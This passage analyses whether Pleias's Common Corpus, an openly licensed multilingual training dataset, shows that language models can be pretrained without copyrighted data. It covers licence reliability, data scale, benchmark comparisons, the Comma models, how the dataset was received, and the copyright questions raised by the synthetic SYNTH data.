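Both studies used Common Corpus as a model's only training data, whereas most developers would combine it with other datasets. In the most relevant experiment on this, which used Common Pile text, Kandpal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens in three equal stages. The first stage was 67% patents and 26% old books, the second used the normal Comma mix, and the third favoured the best sources. The model averaged 53.5% across eleven benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for a model trained the same way on the normal mix throughout.

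So patents and old books can apparently make up nearly a third of a model's training without making it much worse. However, the final stage used a lot of text relevant to the benchmarks, which may have made up for some harm. The experiment also doesn't show any benefit from including such material.

The English benchmarks also don't measure much of what sets Common Corpus apart. Langlais and colleagues tested their own models in many languages, with mixed results. On MultiBLiMP, which tests grammar, their 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7%, against 79.9% for Google's Gemma 3 1B. The Pleias model did much worse than Gemma on two other tests, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 52.6% against 59.4% at choosing the right ending for a story, and 54.1% against 59.3% at judging cause and effect.

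Gemma also differs in its architecture and training, so these results don't isolate the effect of the data. Still, they fit fairly well with the English results, which also suggest that a model can learn grammar from old books and official documents without learning much about everyday life.

These comparisons also give little evidence about French, the language for which outside developers have most clearly used Pleias's data. Neither the story test nor the cause-and-effect test includes French. A direct test would be to train two identical models, one on French web text and the other on the same text with perhaps a tenth replaced by French-PD, and compare them on modern and historical French.

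## Does Common Corpus show that models can be pretrained at scale without copyright problems?

Pleias presented the November 2024 release of Common Corpus as proof that language models don't need copyrighted data. A month later the company released three models, with 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters. Pleias' *They Said It Couldn’t Be Done* calls them the first models trained exclusively on open data.

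The argument is that if a good model can be trained on public-domain and openly licensed text alone, copyrighted text isn't necessary. This holds only if the text is as free of copyright problems as Pleias says, there is enough of it, and the resulting models are competent.

The answer also depends on what "at scale" means. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) wrote that no model trained on open data yet existed "at a meaningful scale". Pleias's co-founder Pierre-Carl Langlais was a co-author, and Pleias had released its models the month before. Either the passage was out of date or the group didn't consider three billion parameters a meaningful scale.

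### Is the text clean?

The most detailed objections come from Kandpal and colleagues, who built Common Pile. One is about OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that lists a licence for each. Pleias took the papers that OpenAlex lists as public domain, CC BY or CC BY-SA (the share-alike version). Kandpal and colleagues left OpenAlex out of Common Pile because they considered its licence data unreliable. OpenAlex supplies 192 billion tokens, or almost 10% of Common Corpus, and Pleias still included it in the version that its 2026 paper describes. Without an error rate, it's hard to tell whether a few thousand papers or a few million have the wrong licence.

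The Common Pile team left out YouTube Commons because of licence laundering, where someone redistributes a copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant. For example, anyone can upload a television programme to YouTube and mark it CC BY. Pleias collected transcripts of about 2.06 million videos and, according to Baack and colleagues, did not exclude any CC BY videos based on their contents. A stricter check was practical, since the Common Pile team picked by hand just over 2,000 channels that publish their own material and still got 1.1 million videos. But the possible damage is fairly small, because the transcripts are only one part of a collection that makes up 3.7% of Common Corpus.

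Kandpal and colleagues also object that Common Corpus doesn't keep full licence information for every document. This was probably true of an earlier version. In November 2024, the AI Alliance's *Pleias Releases Common Corpus, The Largest Open Multilingual Dataset for LLM training* promised provenance only "for each subcorpus". By 11 February 2025, when jmason.ie's blog post *PleIAs/common_corpus* (2025) quoted the dataset's description, Pleias was advertising provenance for individual documents. The description already gave the same token total as the June 2025 paper. The Common Pile team collected their data in late 2024 and may not have checked Common Corpus again before they published.

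Pleias may not have completely fixed its licence labelling. Langlais and colleagues write that each document has a licence in its metadata, but elsewhere they say only that "the vast majority of the corpus" does. Their list of the ten most common licences covers 1,751 billion tokens, leaving 248 billion, or 12% of the corpus. The tenth licence covers only 1.9 billion tokens, so it would take more than 130 other licences to account for the rest. Rarer software licences could explain roughly 48 billion tokens, but a fair amount of the remaining text probably has no licence label or an unusual one.

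Pleias's rules for old books are more cautious. For authors outside the US, it waits until 70 years after the author's death, using dates from libraries and Wikidata. For American authors, it waits until 95 years after publication. If it can't identify the author, it generally uses the 1884 cut-off.

But Pleias applies these rules only where it can't rely on a library's own guarantee. It describes its newspapers from Europeana, a portal for European libraries, as dating from 1618 to 1990. A European newspaper from 1990 would normally still be in copyright. The dates may describe the source collection before Pleias filtered it. If not, Open Culture contains newspapers that are probably still in copyright.

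### Attribution and share-alike terms

Even a correct open licence can come with conditions. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data* (2024) that people had already questioned the code from GitHub and the text from Wikipedia, because most of their licences require anyone who reuses a work to credit its creators.

Someone who redistributes the dataset can give attribution fairly easily, since the metadata has fields for the source and creator. Attribution is much harder for a model because, as Kandpal and colleagues point out about their own dataset, tracing a model's output back to the texts that influenced it is still a research problem. Courts also haven't settled whether a model legally counts as an adaptation of its training data, which determines whether the duty to attribute applies to it at all.

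In the licence table, about 600 billion tokens, or 30% of the corpus, are under the CC BY, CC BY-SA, MIT, Apache and BSD licences, all of which require some form of credit or notice. A developer who wanted text with no conditions would still have about 1.14 trillion tokens, but most of that would be old books and newspapers.

The Dutch GPT-NL project took a middle position. Van Oort and colleagues assume that a model could be an adaptation of its training text, so they reject share-alike text, including Wikipedia, which might oblige them to release their model on the same terms. They accept CC BY and four common kinds of software licence. Even under these rules, six Common Corpus collections, including OpenAlex, supply about 470 billion of the 524 billion tokens in their public corpus. This is the best sign that a legally cautious team outside Pleias finds most kinds of text in Common Corpus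 acceptable. However, they describe judging licences for whole datasets, not for each paper, so their approval doesn't answer the objection to OpenAlex.

Common Corpus is legally safer than ordinary web text, but calling it free of copyright problems is too strong. Baack and colleagues ask governments for a "safe harbor" that would give dataset builders time to correct licensing errors without immediate legal consequences. This request implies that even careful builders expect to make such errors.

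### Is there enough of it?

A common rule of thumb, from the 2022 Chinchilla study, is that a fixed amount of computing power produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, two trillion tokens would suit a model with 100 billion parameters. The filtered selection that Pleias preferred for its own models has about one trillion, enough for 50 billion parameters. For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020.

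Developers now train small models on far more tokens than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run once trained. Langlais and colleagues give the example of Qwen3 0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is 60,000 tokens per parameter, or 3,000 times the Chinchilla figure. At that ratio, Common Corpus would be enough for a model with only 33 million parameters.

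So the answer could be anywhere from 33 million to 100 billion parameters, depending on what one wants from the model. Developers already use enough computing power to train the larger size. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a 100-billion-parameter model trained once on Common Corpus would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, while Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, needed about 1.7 × 10²⁴. But the larger model would cost around 12 times as much to run as Qwen3 8B, which probably wouldn't be worth it if a smaller model trained on more data did equally well.

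Repeating the text would help somewhat, but four passes through Common Corpus would give eight trillion tokens, well below the 14 trillion at the low end of recent practice. The Common Pile team expected diminishing returns when they repeated some of their sources up to 16 times.

Pleias has never claimed that there is enough open text for the largest models. When it announced that it was proving the sceptics wrong, it also conceded that the large open datasets, even combined, were too small for models much larger than a few billion parameters. Langlais and colleagues accept a similar limit for Common Corpus, but argue that much more open text exists but is hard to find online. They may be right, though version 2.5 added only about 13% to the total.

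Greater certainty about licences also means less text. GPT-NL's researchers helped build a web dataset by looking for Creative Commons notices on pages, which gave them 2.76 billion tokens of Dutch. They then rejected share-alike licences and kept only websites whose licence they had confirmed by hand, which left 37 million words, a reduction of more than 98%.

Van Oort and colleagues made up for the shortage by adding about 25 billion Dutch tokens through agreements with news publishers and other partners, partly because their public corpus contained little recent information. These tokens make up about 40% of their model's Dutch training text. They avoided unlicensed data but still needed copyrighted text.

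### Are Pleias's models competent?

Langlais and colleagues compared two of their models with others of roughly similar size. The scores below are percentages averaged over many languages. Guessing would score 50 on all three tests.

| Model | MultiBLiMP (grammar) | XStoryCloze (story endings) | XCOPA (cause and effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 350M | 77.4 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 76.2 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
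| XGLM 564M | 71.1 | 53.7 | 55.0 |
| BLOOM 560M | 68.3 | 53.2 | 54.1 |
| Pleias 1.2B | 79.7 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 79.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 71.0 | 56.9 | 57.4 |
| OLMo 1B | 69.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |

They describe their models as comparable to others of similar size. This is true for grammar, where the 350M model beats two of the three larger models from other developers. The unusual training data also seems to help with grammar. The 1.2B model scores 92.5% on Latin grammar, against 73.0% for Gemma 3 1B, and 88.7% on Ancient Greek, against 75.8%.

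The other two tests are much less favourable. The 350M model comes last in its group on both. The 1.2B model clearly trails Gemma and the somewhat larger XGLM. It beats OLMo, whose developers also publish their training data, but OLMo was built mainly for English and most of these tests are in other languages. On the English story endings, OLMo scores 70.4% and the Pleias model 61.7%, the lowest in its group.

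Langlais and colleagues report no scores for the 3B model, the largest that Pleias trained, and no tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Their results show that Common Corpus can produce a working multilingual model, which is an achievement for a small company, but not that it can produce a good one by current standards. Controlled comparisons by other teams, in which Common Corpus did poorly, also give reason to doubt that it can.

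Pleias got much better results on retrieval, which means answering questions from supplied documents. In its own test, a version of the 1.2B model came third out of 11, slightly ahead of a 3B Llama model. But Pleias generated the test questions by machine and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. It had also given its own models extra training for this kind of task, using billions of tokens of machine-written examples, so the result is weak evidence about Common Corpus.

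It is also unclear whether Pleias used the machine-written text to train the base models. Pleias says in its announcement that it generated over 30 billion words "to supplement our corpus", but the 2026 paper mentions no such supplement. The two accounts agree if Pleias used this text only for the retrieval versions. Otherwise, Pleias didn't train the base models exclusively on Common Corpus.

### The Comma models

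The best evidence that openly licensed text is enough to train a competent model comes from Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared each with models of the same size that had roughly the same amount of training but used unlicensed text.

The one-trillion-token model beat its rivals, including Meta's first Llama 7B, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was especially good at programming and academic questions, and weaker on everyday common sense. The two-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2 7B. It probably could have done better, since the team ran through the same data mix about twice.

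Those competing models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B did better than Comma on most benchmarks, but it was trained on 18 times as many tokens as the longer Comma run, with about 20 times as much computing power. The gap mostly reflects that longer training, so it doesn't show how much quality is lost by using only openly licensed text. It also brings back the question of whether enough open text exists to train for that long.

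TinyComma, a smaller model described in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 170 billion tokens from Common Pile. It was the best of the open models in its size range, but it trailed the Comma models and those trained on riskier data.

Comma is strong evidence for Pleias's general claim but only indirect evidence for Common Corpus, because the Common Pile team prepared their data so differently. Copyright-clean text seems able to match ordinary web data at the scale of models from early 2023, but whether it can do so at the scale of today's leading models is still an open question.

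### Reception

Common Corpus received some official recognition at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the description quoted on jmason.ie, Pleias contributed the dataset "in-kind" to Current AI, an initiative for public-interest AI that launched at the summit. The French state had already supported the project, and Pleias trained two of its models on a publicly funded supercomputer. This support shows that officials liked the idea, but it doesn't show that anyone in government had checked the licences.

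The same description says the dataset meets the requirements of the code that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The code was then only a draft, and it set rules for companies that offer models, so the claim was more a prediction than a finding.

Baack and colleagues put Common Corpus in the highest of their three tiers of openness, above FineWeb and Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo. Langlais co-wrote that paper too. The journalist Glyn Moody gives a more independent endorsement in his Walled Culture article *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* (2026), where he urges governments and publishers to fund the project. But he relies on Pleias's and the AI Alliance's own descriptions of the data.

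No court ruling or copyright law seems to rely on Common Corpus. In his December 2025 slides, Langlais wrote under the heading "Reality hit" that "Most people don't care (even regulators)". The remark is fairly credible because Pleias markets itself as compliant, which gave him reason to say the opposite.

Industry practice also suggests that few developers changed course. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (November 2026), a study of public and practitioner views on AI development, reports that most large-scale pretraining still uses mass-collected data with little regard for licences. One explanation it offers for practitioners' views is that finding rights holders and getting their permission is slow and expensive. Common Corpus was supposed to remove that burden, but developers who believe the law already lets them use web text have little reason to accept a smaller dataset that produces lower-scoring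 models.

### SYNTH and machine-written text

Pleias has since moved towards synthetic data, text that language models write to train other models. Its SYNTH dataset has roughly two million tokens for each Wikipedia article it started from. Pleias used software to turn passages into questions, match these with further passages and have models write text connecting them. It aimed to present the same facts in many ways so that a small model would remember them better.

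If this works, it largely solves the shortage of open text, because developers would need only a modest amount of reliable, well-documented material, which they could expand almost without limit. Langlais reports that one SYNTH model scored better than chance on the MMLU exam after fewer than 10 billion tokens. In the controlled comparison, a model trained on 300 billion tokens of English from Common Corpus still scored at chance. However, SYNTH contains a lot of question-and-answer text, which probably helps on exams.

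Langlais also suggests that synthetic text is in the public domain by default, since it has no human author. That may be right about who owns the new text, but other people could still hold rights in parts of it, because a model can reproduce passages it has memorised. Wikipedia's share-alike terms could also apply if the new text stays too close to an article's wording, although nobody can own the article's facts.

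The more serious problem is the training data of the models that wrote the text. Langlais says Pleias used models with openly available parameters and no restrictions on reusing their output, which addresses the terms of use but not what those models learned from. Willison had already warned in 2024 that if the generators had trained on unlicensed data, this could look like "a form of copyright laundering".

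Synthetic text may still help a company that mainly wants to lower its legal risk, because the company's own model never trains on the original copyrighted works. But Pleias set out to show that copyrighted data isn't necessary. If a generator learned to write and reason from copyrighted books and websites, a model trained on its output depends on those works too. SYNTH can't support Pleias's claim unless its generators were also trained on open text.

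Common Corpus has a mild version of the same problem. Pleias built its OCR corrector, OCRonos, on Meta's Llama 3, which was not trained only on openly licensed data. Stasenko writes in *announcing common corpus* that Pleias also removed some toxic passages and had others rewritten by machine. Correcting "tbe" to "the" hardly transfers anything from Llama's training data, but rewriting a damaged page might transfer some of it.

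Other teams differ on which model outputs they allow in training data. Kandpal and colleagues avoid text generated by language models altogether, yet they used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe their videos. Van Oort and colleagues allow machine translation and rewording if they can trace the source, but reject text that a model generates from what it learned in training. They used Microsoft's Phi-4 to reword facts from Wikidata, relying on its open licence and not requiring its training data to be open. SYNTH falls in between, since its facts have a known source but much of the writing is new.

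Pleias could avoid the problem by generating a dataset like SYNTH with a model such as Comma, which was trained only on open text. Comma would be a weaker generator than the models used for SYNTH, and the results would show how much of SYNTH's success depends on what those models learned from unlicensed data.
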